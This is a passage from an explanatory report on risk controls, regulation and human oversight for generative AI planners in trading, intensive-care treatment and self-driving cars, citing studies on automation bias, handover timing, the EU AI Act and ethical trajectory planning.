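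Trading firms can run large randomized trials more cheaply than hospitals can. A firm can assign each incoming order at random to the new planner or the existing algorithm. Suppose each order takes about an hour, during which the price typically moves by 0.8%, and the planner saves 0.05% per order. About 7,700 orders would give an 80% chance of detecting the saving, and a large broker could collect them quickly. The result reflects how real traders react, but only to orders of that size in the market conditions during the trial.

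### Planning for the worst outcomes

A planner that maximizes average profit may accept a small chance of ruin. Suppose a firm is choosing between two trading plans, each with ten equally likely outcomes measured in thousands of dollars.

| Plan | Ten outcomes, from worst to best | Average | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −300, −100, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 11 | −200 |
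| B | −60, −40, 0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 | 9 | −50 |

The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 20% level, the average result in the worst 20% of cases. Plan A has a slightly higher average profit, but plan B has a much better CVaR. An older measure, value at risk, uses only the boundary of the worst cases, here the second-worst outcome. If plan A's worst outcome were a loss of 3 million instead of 300,000, its value at risk would still be 100,000, but its CVaR would be a loss of 1.55 million.

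CVaR can also be seen as a stress test in which an opponent can make any outcome up to five times as likely as the model predicts. The opponent's best choice is to give the two worst outcomes a probability of one half each, and the average result then equals the CVaR. Dai and colleagues recommend testing decisions against worst-case distributions of this kind. However, this opponent can only change the probabilities of outcomes that the model already generates, so if the model has never generated a crash, CVaR doesn't include one.

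At the 1% level, an estimate from 100 sampled outcomes depends on only one of them. Drawing 10,000 outcomes would give 100 bad cases, but all of them would share the model's errors.

Gong (2026), in *RS-Diffuser*, builds CVaR into a diffusion planner. Diffuser's guidance network predicts only a plan's average reward. RS-Diffuser's network instead predicts a series of quantiles, which are the levels that the reward falls below 5% of the time, 10% of the time and so on. The average of the lowest ones estimates the CVaR, and the sampler follows its gradient:

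$$g_k = \nabla_{\tau^k}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_\alpha|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}_\alpha} z_i(\tau^k, s, k)$$

Here $\tau^k$ is the plan at denoising step $k$, $s$ is the current state, $z_i$ are the predicted quantiles, and $\mathcal{I}_\alpha$ contains those up to level $\alpha$. A user can make the planner more or less cautious by changing $\alpha$, without retraining it.

The tests used simulated robots, not financial tasks. In one group, walking and running robots received occasional large penalties for moving too fast or losing balance. In the other, a robot had to reach a goal when the shortest route crossed a dangerous area. The table shows how caution affected the score of a running robot trained on expert data.

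| Level $\alpha$ | Average score | Average of the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,361 | 826 |
| 10% | 1,409 | 793 |
| 20% | 1,463 | 742 |

Gong found the same pattern with two other sets of training data, so the trade-off is probably real, although each figure varied by more than 100 points between training runs. In the harder navigation task, RS-Diffuser spent 269 time steps in the dangerous area, compared with 292 for the next best planner. It still entered the area because CVaR is used here only as guidance.

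A financial version would have the further difficulty that its training data might contain few severe losses. The robots' penalties occurred often enough in the recordings for the network to learn from them, but a network trained on share prices from 2015 to 2017 would learn that losses on the worst 5% of days are small.

### What bank supervisors expect

From 2011, American banks managed these problems under a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it with SR 26-2.

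The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of validation. Reviewers assess the model's design, assumptions and data. They compare its outputs with what happened. Once the model is in use, staff monitor whether changes in the market have made it less reliable. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes. Banks should consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data or assumptions, as a planner and its generated market might.

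All of this would suit a generative planner, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence) on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. On an ordinary reading, the guidance covers a simpler network that only forecasts prices but not a diffusion planner. The bank still has to decide on suitable controls for the planner.

SR 26-2 isn't binding, even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't apply to hedge funds, which aren't banks.

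The regulators have begun to fill the gap. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, the OCC announced a plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), all three regulators were asking banks what limits they placed on AI agents and how they could shut the agents down.

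On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), lists market activities among the covered uses. The framework bases the level of control on the harm a system could do and whether that harm is reversible. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts documents. Suggested controls include limits on how fast a system can act, automatic cut-offs, kill switches and tested fallbacks. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also lists records detailed enough to reconstruct what the system did. The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank could still deploy a trading planner without meeting any validation standard written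 specifically for generative models.

### Limits outside the algorithm

The rules on orders are stricter, and they apply whatever produces the order. Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The rule lets the broker choose the limits but requires it to control the checks itself, so a customer's planner can't switch them off. Like the safety filters on robots, these checks don't depend on how the planner reached its decision.

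The loss at Knight Capital, an American broker, shows what such limits are meant to prevent, although no learned planner was involved. On 1 August 2012, Knight was using new order-routing software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an obsolete function, and a setting reused by the new software switched it on. The function didn't register when it had completed a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders. While handling 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of $3.5 billion in shares and $3.15 billion in short positions, and lost more than $460 million.

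During those 45 minutes, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them. A firm whose system is sending faulty orders needs a way to stop them before it understands the cause. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but its systems didn't block orders when the account exceeded the limit. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped them almost immediately. The SEC found that Knight had violated Rule 15c3-5, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty.

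Under the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and again before any substantial update, in an environment separate from the live market. The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working under stress. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. When it first runs the algorithm live, it must set limits in advance on things such as the number of instruments, the value of orders and the size of positions.

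A cautious firm would treat retraining a generative planner as a substantial update and repeat the tests. That could be a burden if the planner is retrained every night. The regulation also doesn't specify how many plans a tester should sample.

In live trading, the firm needs limits on the price, size and value of orders, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. It also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange. Cancelling orders would have stopped Knight's positions from growing but wouldn't have closed the ones it already held.

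A planner can satisfy all of these controls and still make bad decisions. With a daily loss limit of $200,000, a planner that loses $50,000 every trading day never triggers the limit but costs the firm $12.6 million a year.

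## What human oversight requires

People can catch faults that nobody wrote a rule for, which is a large part of why laws and guidelines on high-risk AI call for human oversight. For example, a person who reads the accounts will soon notice a planner that loses money every day without reaching its loss limit. Human oversight covers three different jobs, and a planner can be suited to one but entirely unsuited to another.

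### Approving, supervising and setting limits

| Job | Hospital | Car | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each plan before the system acts on it | A doctor signs off every proposed dose | Impossible at ten plans a second | A trader approves the schedule for a large sale |
| Supervise, with the power to intervene | A nurse watches a pump that software adjusts | A safety driver sits behind the wheel | A trader watches the positions and can cancel all orders |
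| Set limits in advance and review the results | A committee fixes maximum doses and audits outcomes | The company decides which streets and weather to allow | A risk committee fixes exposure limits and reads the accounts |

Requiring a doctor to approve every plan suits planners that make infrequent decisions. In a unit with 20 septic patients, each needing a decision every four hours, doctors have to approve 120 plans a day, which takes four hours at two minutes per plan. With hourly decisions, approval would take 16 hours a day, and doctors would start approving plans without reading them.

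Systems can save human attention by asking for approval only where it matters most. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four such points in its governance framework for AI agents: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. A hospital could let software make small changes to a vasopressor dose but require a doctor's approval to start the drug, to give a large volume of fluid or to exceed the patient's own limits. Asking for approval when behaviour is unusual requires a monitor that can recognise it, and the monitors described earlier either missed many failures or raised many false alarms.

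People also move between these jobs as they gain experience. In a 2026 study of its coding agent, Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, whose mistakes are usually easy to undo. It may be less sensible for a planner that directs treatment, because a litre of fluid is hard to remove once a patient has received it.

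### Two seconds, 20 plans and 40 metres

The claim that a human overseer makes the planner safe is strongest for approval and weakest for supervision, which is the kind of oversight people usually have in mind for cars. For the claim to hold, the person must have time to act, be able to tell a bad plan from a good one, have the authority and means to stop it, be paying attention, and do better than the planner after taking over, all in the same emergency. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

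Human oversight first requires enough time to intervene. For example, if a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its safety driver takes two seconds to react to a bad plan, the car covers 40 metres before the driver brakes. In that time, a planner that replans ten times a second produces 20 more plans. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 25 metres, so the driver can prevent a collision only if the danger was visible at least 65 metres away. An automatic check that starts braking within a tenth of a second needs 27 metres.

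Two seconds is also slightly optimistic. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds. Some drivers take much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and their response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At this speed, the slowest would have travelled more than 500 metres before taking over. People react faster in an emergency, so these times are not estimates of emergency braking, but they are a fair guide to how long a car should be able to operate safely on its own after requesting a takeover.

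These figures measure when drivers first act, but drivers take longer to regain steady control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 700 to 800 metres in that time.

A doctor treating a septic patient has hours to act, so there is usually enough time to oversee treatment plans with four-hour steps. In trading, whether there is enough time depends on the fault. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes, which was long enough to act but not to work out what was wrong.

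### Telling a bad plan from a good one

An overseer with enough time still has to recognise a bad plan. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard risk categories, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
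|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement would have been better. Experience helps, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. A systematic review by Goddard and colleagues (2012) found a smaller effect, with wrong advice from decision-support software raising the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The figure may be lower because the review compares people who received bad advice with people who received none.

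Two studies suggest that explaining a model's output does little to change how much clinicians rely on it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When images showed what the biased model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, even though some of the images highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. In the setting closest to a treatment planner, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis. AI suggestions shifted the prescriptions, but adding simple explanations did not change the size of the shift. Whether doctors called the explanations useful did not predict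 whether the explanations influenced them.

Human reviewers can sometimes catch a system's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. This was probably because they had also heard the caller and could look up the family's records, which suggests that a reviewer needs information the planner didn't produce. A doctor at the bedside has some, but a doctor approving doses from a screen that shows only the plan and its forecast blood pressures has very little, since the forecasts come from the same model as the doses.

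An unfamiliar plan from a generative planner may be a mistake or just the less common of two good options, so a reviewer's surprise is a poor guide to whether the plan is sound.

### The power to stop it, and the attention to use that power

A hospital that gives a nurse a stop button also needs to decide whether the nurse may use it without a doctor's permission and what happens next. Stopping a vasopressor can kill the patient, so the button has to trigger one of the automatic fallbacks described earlier. Organisations can also weaken the power to intervene without removing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) points to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. A reviewer who has two minutes per plan and must write a report for each rejection has formal authority to reject plans but little practical ability to use it.

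Keeping a supervisor attentive is harder, because a reliable planner gives them almost nothing to do. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver was looking down until about a second before it. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, so the driver was the main remaining safeguard.

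Making people look at the road doesn't fully solve this. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track and then put a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. They had apparently come to expect the car to deal with it.

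People learn to ignore alarms that go off often. In a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified because the alerts were irrelevant, but the habit of overriding alerts makes it easier to dismiss an important one.

### Taking over from a better planner

For oversight to help, the person's decision must also be better than the one it replaces. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two helped where people were better than the AI, but tended to lower performance where the AI was better, because people overrode good decisions as well as bad ones.

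The mammogram figures give a rough idea of how this happens. If the software's suggestion is right 90% of the time and inexperienced radiologists respond as they did in the experiment, they will be right in $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%$ of cases. Their review would then raise the error rate from 10% to 26%. In practice, radiologists might rely more on software they knew to be that accurate, so the 74% is only an illustration.

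Oversight can still be worthwhile for safety despite an average of this kind. A safety driver who brakes unnecessarily ten times but prevents one fatal crash may lower the average quality of the driving and still be well worth having. The safety value of oversight depends on how the person performs in the rare cases where the planner fails badly, and most experiments contain few of those.

People also lose skills they don't practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, comparing those from before and after the centres began using AI in other examinations. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But a doctor who has approved a planner's doses for three years will have had less practice at choosing them,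 and that skill is most needed when the planner is wrong.

Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably provide it. The evidence supports this conclusion for a planner that acts every tenth of a second, but is more mixed for a treatment plan that a doctor has time to compare with the patient. In that case, how well oversight works depends on what the doctor is shown.

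### An approved plan may not be the plan that runs

Random sampling creates a problem for approval that a conventional planner doesn't have. The doctor approves the septic patient's plan, with 1,000 ml of fluid now, then 500 ml and 250 ml. The software gives the first dose, observes the patient for four hours and samples a new plan. The new plan may use less fluid and more vasopressor even if the patient has responded exactly as forecast, so only the first set of doses the doctor approved was certain to be used.

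A self-driving car can change its plan almost immediately after displaying it. Suppose the planner passes a crate on the left in half its samples, and a screen shows the safety driver a plan that goes left. If the next five plans are sampled independently, the chance that they all go left is about 3%. Designers can make successive plans more consistent, but the displayed plan is still weak evidence of what the car will do in two seconds.

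An approval therefore has to specify what the software may do. The software could carry out the approved table and request approval again before changing it. Or the doctor could approve a range, such as at most 500 ml of fluid and 0.2 µg/kg/min of vasopressor over the next four hours, and the software could replan within it. An automatic check can enforce the range, so part of the approval becomes setting a limit.

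Running the planner again can also mislead reviewers. A second run from the same situation can give a different plan, but it isn't an independent opinion because it comes from the same network with the same errors. Reruns also let people keep going until they get the plan they want. If 10% of plans support a doctor's preferred treatment, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one such plan. A hospital can prevent this by drawing one batch of plans per decision, showing it once, and storing the random seed, the patient data and the model version for any later investigation.

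### Showing several acceptable treatments

Since the sampler produces several plans anyway, software could show the doctor all the good ones. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this called a set-valued policy, and applied it to sepsis records. Instead of the single best treatment, it recommends every treatment whose predicted value is close to the best:

$$\Pi(s) = \{\,a : Q(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\,\}$$

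$Q$ is the predicted value, as before, and $\zeta$ sets the tolerable loss. With $\zeta = 1\%$ and a best predicted survival of 90%, the set includes every option with predicted survival above 89.1%. The numbers below are invented.

| Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Predicted survival | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ml | 0.15 | 90.0% | Yes |
| 250 ml | 0.20 | 89.6% | Yes |
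| 750 ml | 0.10 | 89.3% | Yes |
| 1,000 ml | 0.05 | 84.0% | No |

A doctor who knows that the patient has a weak heart can choose the second row. This lets the doctor apply knowledge the software lacks without overruling it, which is much more natural than saying yes or no to one plan.

Small losses can add up. If each of the doctor's 20 decisions reduced the chance of survival by a relative 1%, it would fall from 90% to about 74%. To prevent this, the method computes $Q$ assuming that the doctor will always choose the worst treatment in each later set. It therefore includes a treatment only if the expected outcome would still be acceptable after those choices.

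The predictions are the larger weakness. Sun and Tang's survival estimates were uncertain by several points, so a difference of 0.7 points inside the set probably means nothing, and even the treatment in the excluded row could be the best. Nobody has shown that such sets improve care for septic patients. In a randomized experiment, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people labelled images and text more accurately when shown conformal prediction sets, but those tasks had known answers.

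When the set is built from a sampler's batch, it is better to group similar plans and show one from each group, unranked unless the evidence supports a ranking. A batch of eight plans may contain seven versions of one treatment and one of another. Showing all eight would make the first treatment look seven times as good, although the count mostly reflects how often past doctors chose it.

### Blending control during a handover

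Human supervision of a car depends on passing control between person and machine without causing an accident. *Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025) uses generative models for this handover, but there the software supervises a human driver and takes over when the driver is about to leave the road.

The driving system has two diffusion models, an evaluator and a copilot. The evaluator was trained on ordinary people's driving, including their mistakes. It uses the last two seconds of driving to sample 15 paths that the driver may intend to take over the next three seconds, and the system intervenes if more than half of them leave the safe area. The copilot was trained only on clean drives, and guidance pushes its plans away from obstacles and the edge of the track.

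Fan and Kennedy blend the driver's and copilot's plans inside the denoising process, because averaging a command to go left with one to go right would lead straight into the obstacle. They add noise to the driver's predicted plan, using the same formula as in training, and let the copilot remove it. A number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets the share of the denoising rounds that the copilot performs. A small $\rho$ adds little noise and keeps the result close to what the driver intended, and at $\rho = 1$ nothing of the driver's plan remains. The handover starts at $\rho = 0.3$, or 15 of the 50 denoising rounds, and rises to 1 over successive replans. In one example, the copilot had full control 0.8 seconds after the trigger.

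The next table compares this with simpler methods in a racing simulator. A handover succeeds if the car stays in the safe area from the trigger until the copilot has full control. Abruptness is the average change in the commands from one step to the next.

| Method | Success | Left the track | Hit an obstacle | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93% | 3% | 4% | 0.08 |
| No safety guidance | 84% | 6% | 10% | 0.09 |
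| Sudden switch to the copilot | 89% | 5% | 6% | 0.52 |
| Averaged commands | 76% | 8% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Full method, real race car | 87% | 5% | 8% | 0.10 |

Averaging is clearly the worst choice. The advantage over a sudden switch is mostly smoothness, because a four-point gap could easily be chance even with 200 handovers per method, and Fan and Kennedy don't say how many they ran. The real car drove on a track marked with tape, using a map prepared in advance and 13 motion-capture cameras to track its position, so the 87% is weak evidence of how it would perform on a public road.

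Most failures in the simulator came from triggering too late, when the car was already in a sharp bend and the copilot could no longer recover. A lower threshold would trigger earlier, but would also take control from drivers who were about to correct themselves. The success rate doesn't measure these unnecessary takeovers, since it counts only what happens after a trigger. The copilot also never hands control back to the driver in the experiment, and human oversight of a planner depends on handovers in that direction.

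### What remote staff can do for a driverless car

Driverless taxis have human support staff who work remotely. Waymo says that its remote assistants don't steer, brake or accelerate. When the car's software is uncertain about a scene, it sends the assistant a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and the assistant answers or suggests a path. The software then determines whether to use the response. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, describes a similar arrangement. Baidu, in China, also has a service that lets staff drive a car remotely in exceptional situations.

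Remote assistance staff can get a car moving again when its planner is uncertain, but they can't help when the planner is confidently wrong, because a planner that hasn't detected a crate in the road won't request help. Even if it did, a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 50 metres during a network delay of a quarter of a second each way and a two-second human reaction. Remote assistance therefore does more for availability than for preventing collisions, and the car has to be able to stay safe while it waits.

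Fleets need few remote assistants as long as requests are spread out. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any moment for roughly 3,000 cars. If each of those cars requested help once an hour and each request took 30 seconds to answer, 25 assistants would be busy at any moment. If every car requested help every ten minutes, the fleet would need 150 assistants, and with only 70 on duty the queue would grow until requests slowed.

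On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit signals that day but also sent a spike of requests for human confirmation. The backlog left some cars standing in the road and added to the congestion. A hospital or trading firm that relies on people to handle exceptions faces the same risk, because conditions that the planner handles badly tend to affect every patient or order at once.

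### Oversight in layers

Even when nobody can correct a plan within a tenth of a second, people can still notice that the planner has failed in the same way 40 times in a month. Gaube and colleagues build their framework around this distinction. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At every layer, they ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, are able to act, and have a workable action available.

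The framework was tried on four cases, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, which differ in ways that matter for a planner.

| | Air traffic control | Automated insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees in real time | Trained controllers and their supervisors | The patient, or a parent or carer |
| What they can check against | Radar, pilots and other staff | Symptoms and a finger-prick test |
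| What they can do | Change or reject advice, ask others, switch a function off | Override a dose, change the target, switch automation off |
| Who looks for patterns | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers | Clinicians, about every three months, and the manufacturer |
| If the system fails | A basic backup for landing all aircraft | Manual dosing |

The controllers have training, colleagues and independent sources of information, and they get some traffic forecasts 20 to 30 minutes ahead. The insulin user may be asleep while the software adjusts the dose. Real-time oversight then depends on an alarm waking somebody, who must work out whether the sensor or the dose is at fault. A treatment planner on a night ward would share some of these problems.

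Filling in the template has practical value. In another case, on hiring, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. However, the template's designers filled it in themselves, and they did not measure errors or injuries. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and whether the framework helps achieve this is still untested.

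An organisation can test its reviewers on a small scale by planting bad plans among those they review. If a hospital plants 100 harmful doses, with a block that prevents any from reaching a patient, and its doctors stop 70, it can estimate that they catch about 70% of such errors. The planted errors should resemble the planner's real ones, and the test has to continue after the first month, when the doctors are used to it.

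### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. It puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Clause | What it requires | What it would mean for a generative planner |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | The interface shows what the planner is about to do, in time to matter |
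| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | It covers hurried approval and repeated runs as well as normal use |
| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, the autonomy and the context, and the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | A planner that controls a pump needs more than one that advises |
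| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | They know which patients or roads the data cover |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers remain aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the planner is wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | They know that a plan is one sample and that later steps may change |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Rejecting a plan is quick and carries no penalty |
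| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The stop button starts a fallback suited to the patient, car or portfolio |
| 14(5) | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on certain remote biometric identifications | Not relevant to planners |

Article 26 adds that the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Together the clauses cover most of the five premises, but they vary in strength. An inspector can check authority and a safe stop. Awareness of automation bias is much weaker protection, since explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track study. The article also requires only that people be able to oversee the system, and sets no reaction time or minimum share of bad outputs that they must catch.

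Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and emergency triage. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that need independent safety assessment under other EU laws, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most systems on sale before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining a planner may or may not count as such a change.

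A vasopressor planner would fall under the 2028 date as a medical device. Meeting Article 14 would not settle its status in the United States, where the FDA asks whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, but the EU has to take its requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Article 14 also doesn't require human oversight of a planner that only trades shares for a firm's own account, because Annex III doesn't list share trading.

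## Turning ethical guidelines into requirements that can be checked

Oversight rules determine who must be able to stop a planner, but not which plans would be wrong. Ethical guidelines address this with principles such as "avoid harm" and "treat people fairly", which no program can test as written. Someone first has to write a specification, choose a measurement and set a threshold, and each step requires decisions that the principle does not settle.

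### From a principle to a threshold

Rule 5 of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) calls for cars that pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, such as cyclists. Taken literally, the rule would stop a car from ever overtaking a bicycle. An engineer might instead specify that the car must leave enough room when it overtakes. To check this, the engineer could measure the smallest gap between car and bicycle in the executed trajectory and set the threshold at 1.5 metres, the legal minimum in German towns.

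Each step narrows the principle. The specification, like the earlier one-metre rule, does not account for speed, and the measurement depends on the car's own sensors. Because no test can show that the car always keeps its distance, somebody also has to decide how many close passes in 10,000 are acceptable.

Healthcare and finance have similar principles. The World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, which ITU (2022) reissued, calls for tests broad enough to reveal differences in performance by race, ethnicity, gender and age. In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, issued 14 principles, which FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints in full. One is that automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage any group unless the firm can justify it. The thresholds in the next table are illustrative.

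| Principle | Specification | Measurement | Threshold | Open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little risk to vulnerable road users | Leave room when overtaking a cyclist | Smallest gap in each pass | 1.5 m in 99.9% of passes | Whether the gap matters more than the speed |
| No worse performance for some patients | Equally ill patients get a vasopressor equally soon | Share treated within an hour, by group | Gap of at most 5 points | What counts as equally ill |
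| No unjustified disadvantage | Small clients' orders fill at prices as good as large clients' | Average cost against the price on arrival | Difference of at most 0.02% | Whether order size justifies a difference |

Whoever sets the requirement may also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose 80% of 900 white patients get the drug within an hour, but only 72% of 100 Black patients do. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 17. The planner fails if the hospital has to show that the gap is below 5 points, but passes if a critic has to show that a gap exists. The WHO guidance recommends oversampling underrepresented groups in training data, and the test data need enough of these patients too.

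The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group, call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. They derive seven requirements from four ethical principles and include a list of questions for developers. One question is whether the developer has a procedure for avoiding unfair bias. A developer with such a procedure can truthfully answer yes even if the system is heavily biased, because the list sets no thresholds.

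### A planner with ethics in its cost function

A system can meet a threshold for total harm and still increase the harm to one group. Under the German commission's rule 2, automated driving is justifiable only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Automated cars that cut a city's road injuries from 100 a year to 60 would meet that condition even if injuries to cyclists rose from 10 to 15.

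Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, made the distribution of risk part of the planning itself. They drew on the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), which contains 20 recommendations by a separate expert group. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. It samples many paths by a fixed scheme and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user.
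2. It sorts the paths into validity levels. A path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable value, $R_{\max}$, is available only if there is nothing better.
3. It gives each path in the best available level a cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If no path is valid, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and starts again.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability is based on a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go. A formula fitted to American crash reports estimates harm as the chance of a serious injury, given the sudden change in velocity and the point of impact. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 8 metres per second hits a cyclist crossing its path at 4 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's velocity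 changes by 8.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A separate formula for people not enclosed in a vehicle raises the cyclist's estimated harm.

The planner takes a path's risk to be the highest risk at any moment along it, because the risks at successive moments are not independent. This can underestimate the total risk. If the collision probability is 1% at each of five moments and the harm is constant, the total probability is between 1% and 5%, but the planner uses 1%.

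The harm formula leaves out age and gender, in line with the German commission's rule 9, which prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features. But older pedestrians are more easily injured, so a formula that ignores age tends to underestimate the harm to them.

The risk cost combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B\,(J_B - J_R) + w_E\,J_E + w_M\,J_M$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$, over the $n$ road users. Minimizing it minimizes the total risk.
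- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two road users, so it penalizes inequality.
- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma \ge 1$.
- $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$ reduces the weight on people who are responsible for the danger, where $r_i$ is at least 0 and less than 1. It covers breaking traffic rules, driving a heavy vehicle and having had other options.

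The maximum acceptable risk in step 2 is a fifth principle. Geisslinger and colleagues intend that the planner never gain by endangering a responsible person. As printed, the formulas don't ensure this, because $J_B$ is divided by the number of road users, $n$, and $J_R$ isn't. With five road users and $r_i = 0.3$, the two terms give that person's risk a combined weight of $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so a higher risk lowers the cost. Dividing $J_R$ by $n$ as well would correct this.

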